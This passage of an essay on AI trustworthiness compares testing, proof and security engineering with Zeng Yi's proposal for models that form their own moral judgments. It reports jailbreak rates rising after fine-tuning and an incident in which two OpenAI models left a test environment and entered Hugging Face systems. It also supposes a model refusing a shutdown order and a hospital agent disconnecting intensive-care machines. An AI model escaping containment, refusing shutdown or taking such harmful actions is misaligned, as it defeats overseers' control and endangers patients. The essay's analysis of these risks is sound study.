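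Test results also go out of date when a model changes. When Qi and colleagues trained a random 10% of Llama 3's parameters to sort news stories, a harmless task, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 30.5% to 46.8%. A customer relying on a certificate issued before that training would have underestimated the risk. Yun Xiaochun of the Chinese Academy of Engineering similarly said at the Cybersecurity Week forum that people who protect the AI supply chain need to watch how its parts change as well as what they are, according to 大众新闻. Retesting after every significant update is expensive but hard to avoid.

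Some risks come from behaviours that nobody has thought to test for. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University who also heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing, has worked with his team to catalogue 176 types of negative human behaviour. Fewer than 30 have appeared in large models so far, according to 中国新闻网's *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (2026), a news agency report of a forum in July. Zeng concludes that many risks have yet to surface. He may be right, but some of the remaining types may never appear in a machine. The count is a good reason to test for more behaviours, though it is weak evidence of what those tests will find.

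Proof is better than testing where it is possible. A differential privacy guarantee, for example, holds whatever method the attacker uses. Nobody has a comparable theorem showing that a model will not help a criminal, partly because nobody can define precisely what counts as help. Developers can therefore prove some parts of trustworthiness, but they have to test for the others and monitor the model in use.

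### Attackers or the system itself

The threats Ren names in his two abstracts all involve either data or people who tamper with a system. Zeng worries more about the system itself. According to 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), he said at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026 that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, and that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction has always existed.

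Three weeks later, in remarks reported by 中国新闻网, he argued that scattered defences can't cover every risk, so developers should give models the ability to perceive themselves, take another's point of view and experience empathy. He said a model could use these abilities to form its own moral judgments. He would combine this approach with outside governance by several parties.

Zeng's idea is attractive because rules cover only the cases their writers foresaw. An agent with some grasp of why people forbid theft might refuse a new kind of fraud that no filter recognises. But his proposal has two serious problems. A developer would still need to find out whether the model's moral judgment was real, largely through tests, with all their limits. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with his call for control, because a model that makes its own moral judgments may also refuse an operator's order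 to shut down.

The London signatories are closer to Ren, because nearly all of their statement concerns people with bad intentions. They expect that within a year small groups with few resources will have some of the cyberattack abilities that only states used to have, and that dangerous biological abilities will spread later. They mention loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems only near the end, as a future risk. But they write mainly about people who use AI to attack others, whereas Ren writes about people who attack the AI system itself. A model could be secure in Ren's sense, with its data safe and its commands genuine, and still help an authorized user shut down a power grid.

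In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, 中国新闻网 reported. The agency's report mentions no outside attacker. The incident supports Zeng's view that a system's own behavior can be the danger, and suggests that a list of only outside threats is incomplete. Ren has made no known comment on it.

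Security engineering is still relevant after the incident, however. To Hugging Face, the models were intruders, and the usual defences apply to any intruder: narrow permissions, separate networks, close monitoring and a reliable way to cut off access. An engineer with Ren's training already assumes that any part of a system may turn hostile, and can extend that assumption to the model without deciding whether it has goals.

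His group's research has also moved somewhat closer to Zeng's concern. Qi and colleagues work on a model's conduct from the inside by looking for the parameters that make it refuse harmful requests. But they train it to give safer answers, which is far from the moral understanding that Zeng wants.

The two views lead to different fixes. Suppose an agent that defends a hospital's network disconnects the machines in intensive care. If an intruder sent it a false alarm, the hospital needs to authenticate the agent's inputs. If the alarm was genuine and the agent prioritized network security over the patients, better authentication won't help, and the hospital has to retrain the agent or remove its ability to disconnect those machines.
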